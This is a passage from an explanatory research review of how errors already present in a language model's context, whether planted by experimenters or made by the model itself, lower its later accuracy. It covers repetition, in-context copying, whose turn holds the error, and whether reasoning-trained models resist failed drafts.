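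Measurements on newer models suggest that some drift occurs. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small "student" model on reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after the teacher's, and found that the gap widened with length. This is limited evidence of drift, because two correct solutions that take different routes would also lead to different next tokens. They found a similar widening in the teacher's predictions when it had to continue the student's reasoning. That is a problem for DAgger-style training, which relies on an expert who knows what to do after the learner's mistakes.

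*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) has a better control, though its model writes streams of trading messages instead of prose. The paper compares the model's continuations with real ones over 500 messages, and the same measure stayed flat when real continuations were compared with each other. Training with a signal based on whole sequences reduced the build-up of error by 26%, while more ordinary training made no clear difference. These results support the idea behind Ranzato's remedy, at least for this kind of data.

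### Unfamiliar text or a familiar pattern

Exposure bias is one explanation of self-conditioning. Under this explanation, the model predicts badly because a history full of wrong answers is unlike its training data. Sinha and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model continues the pattern of errors. If so, it may be accurately predicting how such a history would continue. They compare this behaviour with in-context learning, in which models pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

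An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 99% of training texts come from careful authors, who get 1% of sums wrong, and 1% come from careless authors, who get half of them wrong. A perfect predictor of these texts starts with an error rate of 1.5%. After one wrong answer, the probability that the author is careless rises from 1% to 34%, which raises the chance of another wrong answer to 17%. After two wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next is also wrong is 48%.

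This predictor has no exposure bias, because the text it generates has exactly the same distribution as its training text. Its mistake is to treat its own output as evidence, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and a model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. But the chosen box always held the prize in its training data, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. In theory, the remedy is for the model to leave its own actions out of the evidence and learn only from their results. In the example with the sums, the error rate would then stay at 1.5% after a wrong answer.

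In the same example, the perfect predictor's error rate, averaged over many runs, is 1.5% at every turn. Runs with early errors get worse, but the many runs without them get slightly better, and the two effects cancel exactly. Pattern continuation by a perfect predictor can therefore explain why planted errors do harm, but not why average turn accuracy falls in unedited runs. That fall must have some further cause, such as longer contexts, larger sums, or a model that reacts to errors more strongly than its training text would justify.

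The planted-error results fit the pattern account somewhat better, since even the largest models lost accuracy on error-filled histories. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, we would expect models with broader training to lose less accuracy. But long conversations in which an assistant keeps getting sums wrong may be rare in training data, so an error-filled history may still be less familiar than a healed one.

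Work on repetition gives evidence for both accounts. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that get stuck repeating the same text while solving competition mathematics problems. A model's confidence in the repetition grows as it repeats itself, as we would expect if it were continuing a pattern. If it were failing because the text was unfamiliar, its confidence should fall.

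But when the software always picked the most probable token, a small student model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger teacher model it had learned from looped in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher. In one case, the researchers gave the teacher the student's text from just before a loop, and the teacher made progress. So the text alone did not force the repetition, and the student's imperfect learning must have contributed.

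Pipis and colleagues also describe a model that reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. The model may not have been copying its earlier attempts, because a model that is bad at one kind of step tends to fail at it in the same way each time, even when the earlier attempt is no longer in the context. Planting errors rules this out as an explanation of self-conditioning, because the experimenter decides where the earlier errors go.

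The shuffled-text result from He and colleagues fits neither account well. The text was very unlike the training data and had an obvious pattern, but their model soon returned to normal sentences. But the model was tiny by current standards, and larger models are better at picking up patterns from the context.

A more direct test would be to plant answers that are strange but correct, such as totals in an unusual notation, and compare their effect with that of ordinary-looking wrong answers. The strange answers should also reduce accuracy if unfamiliarity is the cause, but should have little effect on it if the model is continuing a pattern of errors.

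The accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the same behaviour. Teacher forcing gives a model few examples of its own mistakes followed by a correct answer, so it learns little about how to recover. Instead, it continues in the same way, which usually works in text prediction. Training on histories that contain the model's own errors, with correct answers as the targets, would address both causes, because such histories would become familiar and a right answer would become the most likely continuation of a wrong one.

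## What a model copies from its earlier mistakes

If models make more mistakes because they continue a pattern in their context, it matters which pattern they pick up. A wrong answer in the history can affect later answers in three ways. The model may carry the wrong value forward, using it as the starting point for a step that it then gets right. It may repeat the wrong answer. Or it may make new mistakes, unlike the old ones, more often than it otherwise would. Suppose the last total in a running sum should have been 35, the model wrote 45, and the next word is worth 4:

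| Next answer | What the model has done | Score under turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | carried the wrong total forward | correct |
| 45 | repeated the wrong answer | wrong |
| 52 | made a new mistake | wrong |

Carrying forward, repetition and new mistakes each need their own test, because all three fill a history with wrong answers. An experimenter can detect carrying forward by changing one value and checking whether later values shift by the same amount. The experimenter can detect repetition by counting the wrong answers that match the planted one and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. The remaining wrong answers are new mistakes. Turn accuracy does not count carried values as errors, so the drop that Sinha and colleagues measured after planting errors must come from repeated answers, new mistakes or both.

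### Earlier replies as examples

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, could explain all three effects. For example, a prompt might list ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with an eleventh review, which the model then labels in the same way. A long conversation is also a series of inputs, each followed by a reply. The model's earlier replies can therefore act as examples of how to reply, even when they contain mistakes.

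In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how bad examples affect older models such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They gave the models labelled texts in which each class always had the same false label. After 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that fitted the false rule about twice as often as it had without examples, so it was not just picking labels at random.

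The false examples lowered the model's accuracy late in its computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and when the researchers switched off every layer of GPT-J after the sixteenth, its accuracy with false examples rose from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with correct examples barely changed. Switching off only those late layers' attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier tokens, worked equally well.

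Some of these heads specialise in copying. An induction head, as *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines it, handles the simplest case. If the current token appeared earlier, the head raises the probability of the token that followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) works through the sequence A B C A B. An earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's internal representation, so the representation of C includes information about B. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to find the position of C and raises the probability that C comes next.

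Halawi and colleagues found heads that work similarly, but match categories instead of exact tokens. If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as sports, such a head makes "sport" more likely as the label for beet. Removing the five strongest of these "false induction heads", about 1% of all heads in GPT-J, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with false examples and prompts with correct ones, while removing five random heads barely helped.

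That leaves most of the gap unexplained, and other work also suggests that copying does not depend on a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing heads reduced copying ability almost steadily from the start, as it would if nearly all heads contributed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the strongest induction head in small open models reduced copying from the context. Removing the non-attention part of the same layer did at least as much damage. These experiments used labelled examples and repeated strings, so they show how a network can copy mistakes, but not that the same parts cause self-conditioning in a long task.

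### Repetition that feeds itself

The way copying builds up is clearest in repeated text. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a small model the same sentence up to 100 times and measured the probability of its tokens at each repeat. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probability kept rising with each repeat until it levelled off.

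Repetition most increased the probability of sentences that the model already considered likely. A model usually writes text to which it gives a high probability, so this result suggests that it could repeat its own mistakes more readily than mistakes planted by an experimenter. But the difference may be smaller in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested models of up to 65 billion parameters and found that repetition could raise the probability of even strings of random words to almost 1. In a simpler example, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

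The effect also appeared when only part of a sentence was repeated. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random ones each time. After several repeats, the first token raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to 0.2 if other tokens stood between them. A history of replies that share a format but differ in content could create similar links between tokens.

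Yan and colleagues traced models' tendency to repeat to patterns in ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model that learns to predict such text well will also learn to predict repetition.

More repetition can sometimes reduce copying, however. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured the probability of a repeated word at two places. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of repeats and levelled off at about 20 repeats. One clause later, it rose at first and then fell in all 13 models tested. In a conversation, a new input always separates the last answer from the next one, so experiments with unbroken repetition may overstate how much a long run of identical answers affects the next answer.

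Similar behaviour appears in models that produce speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with two models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often both models said it over the next 20 seconds.

Models can also repeat themselves without copying examples. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second kind of repetition, which appears early in training and needs no repeated text in the prompt. It occurs when the network's attention concentrates on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. A model that repeats itself late in a task may therefore have this simpler problem, rather than be copying its earlier output.

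### Carrying a wrong value forward

When Serval raised Qwen3-8B's count by ten, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs, even though the correct count on the previous line made the jump visible in the context. This experiment isolates the effect of an earlier error better than the running sum does, because the model hardly ever gets a counting step wrong.

In a second set of 20 runs, Serval made the same change but put an exact reminder of the last valid count before each later message. The model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step and always within two. So it could use the right number when given it explicitly, but did not recover that number from its own history.

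Serval points out that several mechanisms would produce this behaviour. The model may treat its last answer as authoritative, apply the rule "previous number plus one", or continue a pattern of rising numbers. It was also told to carry the count forward, so continuing from the last line is a reasonable way to follow the instructions. The result is consistent with in-context learning, but a simple program that adds one to the last number it wrote would produce it too. Carrying a mistake forward is therefore weak evidence that mistakes make a model less competent.

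One reminder was much less reliable than a repeated one. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which by itself caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. With an exact reminder before every message as well, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs. When Serval instead gave a single reminder just after the first error, the results in the 15 runs that had an error were:

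| Effect of a single reminder | Runs |
|---|---|
| The count never became correct again | 5 |
| It was correct only briefly | 1 |
| It recovered, then went wrong later | 4 |
| It recovered and stayed correct to the end | 4 |
| The run ended too soon to tell | 1 |

The runs with no recovery suggest that a model can follow a false number in its own latest line over a true one in the user's message. The later relapses are harder to interpret, because the irrelevant text was still there and could have caused new errors.

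Models may also copy a stated answer even when the steps shown contradict it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems in which the steps were right but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, gave it in 30% of cases, and a Qwen model with 32 billion gave it in 1%. Larger models seem better at ignoring a wrong answer when they are shown the correct steps.

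### Repeating the same wrong answer

*Pigeonholing* measured repetition directly, using a scripted conversation in which the user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without comment. The researchers repeated this exchange up to ten times before letting the model answer. In a second version, the user suggests the wrong answer when asking the question.

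The commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse after errors were planted in the assistant's earlier turns. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% in coding after five planted errors, and by 37% on geometry questions. Each model's coding test used 50 problems it had failed on its first try, so the coding result applies to problems near the limit of its ability.

The loss grew with the number of planted errors. In three small open models, the average loss over six sets of multiple-choice questions ranged from 10% to 42% after one error and from 24% to 62% after five. The researchers then tested seven open models on difficult science questions with four options each and counted how many wrong answers matched the planted one. They also measured how varied the answers were by asking each of 50 questions 50 times and computing the entropy. An entropy of 2 means the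 model chooses evenly among all four options, 1 could mean an even choice between two, and 0 means it always gives the same answer.

| Model | Wrong answers identical to the planted one, after 2 errors | After 10 errors | Entropy with no planted answers | Entropy after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
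| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The researchers picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model that ignored it would still match it by chance in one third of its wrong answers. The 45% for Gemma2-2B after two errors is therefore not far above chance, but after ten errors the figures for all the models are far above it.

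The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many errors are copies. Suppose 90% of wrong answers match the planted one. Without copying, two thirds of the model's errors would differ from the planted answer, so the 10% that differ imply that about 15% of all errors are not copies and the other 85% are. After many planted errors, most of the wrong answers on these questions are therefore copies.

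The fall in entropy shows that the models also became more consistent. They did so even when the planted answers were correct, so they were not responding only to errors. In a separate coding test, the researchers planted working but unusual solutions to five problems. After a planted solution had appeared five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same solution in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. It had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different solutions to them. This growing certainty suggests that the models were continuing a pattern, and it also occurred in the reasoning loops that Pipis and colleagues studied.

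A model could solve a problem reliably in a fresh conversation and still get it wrong when the conversation already contained wrong answers. The researchers had expected models to be most vulnerable on questions that were hard for them, but a model's accuracy on a question beforehand was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after errors were planted. The correlation generally weakened further as the number of errors grew.

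The design makes repetition especially likely because the history shows the same question with the same answer several times. An agent that keeps retrying a failed repair sees a similar history, but a model keeping a running total does not, since each turn requires a different number. Checking whether answers match also misses cases where a model may follow the same flawed approach to a different wrong answer, as *Contextual Drag* found with failed attempts at reasoning problems.

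In a running sum, the model may be copying something more general than a particular answer. Halawi and colleagues found that labels chosen at random also reduced GPT-J's accuracy, by 15 points after 40 examples, although random labels follow no learnable rule. GPT-J may have picked up only that the labels in this prompt do not depend on the text, or it may have copied the label of the most similar earlier text. An experiment could test what happens in the running sum by planting totals in which each step adds ten too many. If the model's next answer also added ten too many, it would have copied a rule. If its mistakes varied, it would have learned only that answers in this conversation tend to be wrong.

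### Whether it matters whose mistake it is

In the planted-error experiments, the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves and put them where the model's replies would normally appear. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model's own mistakes have a special effect on it, as the name "self-conditioning" suggests. They also leave open whether the same mistakes would do as much harm elsewhere in the context.

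*Pigeonholing* shows that mistakes can mislead a model whether or not they appear to be its own, though which kind did more harm varied by task. In coding, one wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 45%, compared with 36% for five wrong assistant replies. On the mathematical questions, the losses were similar, at 39% and 37%. On controversial claims, where the models normally gave the same opinion more than 95% of the time, an opposing opinion changed 28% of answers when it appeared as the assistant's earlier reply and 18% when it came from the user. The two versions also differed in wording and number of repeats, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of authorship.

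Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, made a closer comparison with one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, and tried to get it to abandon its correct answers with a note saying that another participant had chosen a different option. Before the note, the model saw its earlier worked solution, presented with identical text as either its own previous turn or another participant's solution. Seeing the solution reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points when it was presented as the model's own and by 22.2 when it was presented as someone else's. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data are still compatible with a difference of up to about five points between the two presentations.

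Having an earlier solution in the context made the model more likely to keep wrong answers as well. When given a note naming the right option, the model corrected 80% of its wrong answers if its earlier solution was not in the context, but only 23% if the solution was there as its own turn. Part of the difference arose because the model changed its answers less often with the solution in the context, even without a note.

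Seeing a bare earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, showed it advice from a supposed second model, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when it couldn't. This comparison doesn't show whether the effect depends on the answer being the model's own.

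Who gave an answer could matter more when the answer is just a letter, because several sentences of reasoning can persuade a model whoever wrote them, and a letter contains no argument. Ni also tried replaying only the conclusion, but too many outputs were unfinished to tell whether another participant's conclusion protected the answer. The running sum is closer to the experiment with letters, since its history contains only totals. Repeating it with the same wrong totals in a log kept by someone else would show whether turn accuracy falls as much.

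Authorship seems to matter more for whether a model corrects a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

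A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in user messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors included trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, which the models clearly had the knowledge to correct.

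The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can begin by disagreeing, but when the error is in its own reply, it has to continue from a statement that already looks finished, and it may stop there. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, which suggests that much of the problem is getting the model to reconsider at all. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the role in which the text appears. In a long task, most old mistakes are in completed turns, and the model begins a new reply after each of them, so the blind spot could be smaller there.

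Tsui found some direct evidence that a model's chance of correcting an error depends on whose message contains it. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui computed the average difference in internal activity between an error in the model's reply and the same error in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while a model processed an error in its own reply made the model correct the error more often. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a correction.

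The blind spot also looks less important for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most natural mistakes went unnoticed whether they appeared as the model's own or the user's, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

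## Whether reasoning-trained models resist their earlier errors

Tsui argued that models fail to correct themselves because ordinary training examples rarely contain a "wait" followed by a second look. Thinking models learn to write such text and can work out a step before committing to an answer, so they might be much less affected by mistakes in their context. This was true on the running-sum task, but most of them did considerably worse on hard problems when the context contained a failed solution.

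### The running sum with reasoning switched on

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. With thinking disabled, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

This comparison is fairly clean because the same Qwen3 model can either write a reasoning trace first or answer at once. The visible history was also of the same kind in both modes, because the software deleted each old trace and kept only the totals.

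Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards results, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern of wrong answers. The other is that a model reasons about each new turn independently when its reasoning traces from earlier turns have been removed.

Qwen3 resists planted errors only when thinking is switched on, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not remove the tendency from the network as a whole. The training could still be part of the explanation if its effects appear only when the model reasons.

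Sinha and colleagues also read some of the traces and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably the models still used the latest total, since without it they would have to add up a hundred values again, but looked no further back.

The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved when a separate test prompted them to check their previous total at each turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the new value. Their traces showed overthinking and sometimes arithmetic mistakes during the check. Their resistance to planted errors therefore seems to come from relying little on the history rather than from correcting it.

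The planted-error test may also be too easy to reveal a small effect. If reasoning cuts the error rate on a single addition to 0.1%, and a history full of mistakes raises it to 0.5%, we would expect less than one error per 100 runs in either condition. The results would look the same even though mistakes had become five times as likely. Thinking models did make more errors when they received ten words per turn, so planting errors in that version would be a harder test.

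### Prompted reasoning in Gemma3

Chain-of-thought prompting asks an ordinary model to write out its working before it answers. When Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3, accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so writing out the working is not enough to protect every model. The experiment differed from the Qwen3 one in several ways, which makes it hard to say what Gemma3 lacked.

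Gemma3 tended to copy the format of its earlier replies. When the researchers removed the old working from the history, the models soon stopped writing any, even though they were instructed to show it. The working therefore had to stay in the context, which filled up much faster.

The researchers also had to invent working for every planted mistake. If they had changed only the final totals, the history might have shown "35 + 4 = 39" followed by the answer 52. A model reading many such turns might learn to distrust its working, which is a different problem from making more mistakes. They therefore wrote a program to generate false working, but this can contain either a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and one may do more harm than the other. Even a correct history is difficult to produce, since a model's real working can reach the right total through two errors that cancel out.

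The Gemma3 and Qwen3 tests differed in the model family, the training, the form of the planted errors, and whether earlier reasoning stayed in the context. A better test of the second explanation would keep Qwen3's own reasoning traces in its history, including the mistakes. This matters for current systems because Anthropic's software keeps old traces by default for its newer Opus models. If deleting the traces protected Qwen3, those models may not have the same protection.

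### A failed solution to the same problem

*Contextual Drag* tested 11 thinking models on eight tasks. Four were problem sets from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The others were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), CRUXEval-I (reasoning about code) and the Game of 24 (a number puzzle).

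The researchers first let the open models try every problem from scratch. For each task, they chose the three best models and used those models' failed solutions as drafts. They kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. This left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, for example, and 569 of the 2,629 questions in MMLU-Redux. The reported losses therefore apply to problems near the limit of what good open models can do. They would probably be smaller over a whole test, which contains many easy questions.

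Each model then tried every remaining problem 16 times from scratch and 16 more times with one or two failed drafts in the prompt. The model was instructed to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write its own complete solution. The drafts included only the finished write-up, without the reasoning trace.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had one of the weakest results. A single failed draft cut its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 51.88% to 17.50%. GPT-5's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell only from 87.50% to 81.73%, or 12 fewer correct answers out of 208. GPT-5 made 16 attempts at each problem, so a large change on one problem could account for the whole drop. On HMMT 2024, GPT-5 did slightly better with a failed draft than without one.

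Pooling the four contests gives a more stable comparison, with 960 attempts in each condition:

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 17.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.9% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 75.5% | 61.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.2% | 94.6% |

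The open models clearly lost accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost so little that the drop might have disappeared with a different set of 60 problems. Because of the cost, the researchers tested these two models only on the contests. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always solved those problems, which left little room for an effect to show.

On other tasks, a second failed draft often lowered accuracy further. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the Game of 24 puzzles from scratch, 43% with one failed draft and 25% with two. Extra attempts did not make up for the loss. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in five tries fell from 83% to 40% with one failed draft in the context.

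The condition with a draft also adds the job of checking it, which accounts for some of the loss. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6% with no draft, 20.5% with a draft and an instruction to check it, and 42.3% when the researchers kept the draft but removed the instruction. The instruction therefore caused more than half of the model's loss on those problems. But it helped Qwen3-32B on GPQA, where accuracy was 34.2% with the instruction and 22.7% without it. The GPT-OSS models seem to handle this kind of prompt badly, so GPT-OSS-20B's drop probably overstates the harm that a failed draft does by itself.

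### Measuring the resemblance between attempts

A wrong draft could reduce accuracy simply by distracting the model, so *Contextual Drag* tested whether the new attempts resembled the old ones. It used the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each number once and combining them with +, −, × and ÷.

Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where a change adds, deletes or relabels one point. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the failed draft is ((1 + 2) − 3) × 4, which equals 0:

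| New attempt | Value | Changes from the draft | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 | 24 | the minus becomes a plus | 1 |
| ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4 | 24 | the plus and the minus both become × | 2 |

A short distance means only that the model has kept much of the draft's structure. It doesn't mean the model failed, since both new attempts are correct.

Solutions that models wrote after reading a failed draft were significantly closer to it than solutions they wrote from scratch. The gap remained when the researchers deleted a sentence from the prompt that said the model could reuse sound ideas from the draft. The models therefore reused part of the failed draft's structure.

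### Why marking a draft as wrong is not enough

If the models had merely failed to notice the mistakes, telling them should solve the problem. The researchers changed the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its final answer. On AIME 2024, this made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which again scored 17.5%. GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with the label than without it, while Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B recovered part of their losses:

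| Model, on AIME 2024 | No draft | Draft without a label | Draft labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |

MMLU-Redux was an exception. Five of the six models in this test did better on it with a labelled draft than with none. Its questions have four answer options, so a draft known to be wrong rules one out. GPQA questions also have four options, yet all six models did worse on them with a labelled draft than from scratch, so the harm from seeing the draft outweighed the benefit of eliminating an option.

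A label marks the final answer as wrong but doesn't show where the reasoning first failed. A model can reject the answer and still keep the faulty step that led to it. This would explain why solutions to the Game of 24 stayed closer to the draft even when the prompt labelled it incorrect.

The researchers also looked at attempts in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. This selection favours attempts that were already going well, so it should overstate accuracy. Finding the error was enough for some models but clearly not for others. Nemotron-7B reached 83.1% on AIME 2025 in these attempts, compared with 67.8% from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% from scratch.

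*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the difference. Ruling out one failed attempt hardly narrows the search for a solution, because many other wrong attempts remain. A failed attempt is much more useful if the model can estimate where it first went wrong, because the model can then rule out every attempt that starts the same way. Under this theory, failed drafts should help models that are good at locating the first error.

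Most of the drafts in these tests came from other models, but *Contextual Drag* also tested GPT-OSS-20B on its own work. The model solved a problem from scratch, then repeatedly revised its latest solution. Its average accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved. Because the drafts could be right or wrong, the decline means that the model spoiled correct solutions more often than it repaired wrong ones. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that suffered most from failed drafts, so the result may not hold for other models.

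### Why the two sets of results differ

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled resisted errors in the running sum and lost heavily in *Contextual Drag*. Training a model to reason is therefore not enough to protect it in general. The experiments also differed in what the model could see of its earlier work and in what it had to do next:

| Experiment | Reasoned before answering | Earlier work in view | Next task | Errors lowered accuracy |
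|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum, Qwen3 without thinking | no | totals only | a new step | yes |
| Running sum, Qwen3 with thinking | yes | totals only | a new step | no |
| Running sum, Gemma3 with prompted reasoning | yes | totals and working | a new step | yes |
| *Contextual Drag*, Qwen3 with thinking | yes | a full failed solution | the same problem | yes |

The first two rows show that reasoning at the current turn helps when the task is a small new step. They don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, and *Pigeonholing* gives some evidence that reinforcement learning does little on its own. The researchers used it to train small models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, then tested them with three wrong answers in the history. Qwen3-4B's average on three reasoning benchmarks went from 58.8% before training to 58.6% after, while Gemma2-2B's rose from 22.2% to 28.8%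 and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 40.2% to 39.5%. The training was short and used a narrow set of questions, so the results are weaker evidence about models that learned to write long traces.

The removal of old traces doesn't explain the difference either, because the software removed them in both Qwen3 experiments. But a failed solution still contains working after its trace is removed, so the model can reuse its method, intermediate results or argument, any of which may be wrong. When the history contains only a total such as 412, the model can reuse only the number. The Gemma3 result fits this explanation, since its history also contained faulty working.

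An earlier wrong answer alone can mislead a reasoning-trained model. In *Pigeonholing*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate on geometry questions when the conversation history showed it giving a wrong answer to the same question, with no working. The researchers capped its reasoning at 2,048 tokens, so it might have resisted the error better with a higher limit.

The most likely explanation seems to be what the model is asked to do next. In a running sum, the answer at turn 100 depends on a new word, so there is rarely any reason to repeat an old total. When the same problem comes up again, the old answer could also be the new one, and a model that can't quite solve the problem has little reason to reject it. The instruction to check a draft also draws the model's attention to the faulty reasoning. Nothing in the running sum did this, and the traces suggest that the models mostly ignored their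 history.

Reasoning before answering does not prevent a model from copying its earlier replies when a request is repeated. *Pigeonholing* gave models open-ended questions from real users and sampled 50 replies to each. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 49 different replies on average, but only 8 when its history already contained the same reply five times. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, went from 48 to 46. The repeated replies were not mistakes, and a user who asks the same question again may want the same answer.

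These comparisons change several things at once, so they can't settle the question. Two additions to *Contextual Drag* would help. One would show the model a failed solution to a different problem, which would keep faulty reasoning in the context but make the old answer useless. The other would show only the wrong final answer to the same problem. If the harm comes from repeating the problem, the second should do more harm than the first.

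Until someone runs such tests, the safest reading is that reasoning protects a model from its earlier errors when each step is easy and new, but much less when it retries something it has already failed. Many long tasks contain both kinds of step. For example, an agent doing a company's accounts mostly makes new entries, but it has to go back over its own work when the books don't balance.

### Errors inside a single reasoning trace

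Deleting old traces can't protect a model from mistakes in the trace it is still writing, because everything it has written in the current turn stays in its context. *Contextual Drag* suggests that failed branches of a long trace could bias what follows, much as a failed draft does, but leaves the question to future work.

Long traces can be very reliable when the steps are simple. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words in one turn and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, missed that threshold with just four words. R1, the thinking version of the same model, met it with over 100. Among the commercial models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

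Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 steps. But it provides little evidence about self-conditioning, because most runs of this length contain no uncorrected mistakes that could lead to later ones.

What happens after a mistake is more informative. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o look for flaws in 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They then calculated the recovery rate, which is the share of flawed traces that still ended in the right answer:

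| Benchmark | Thinking models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
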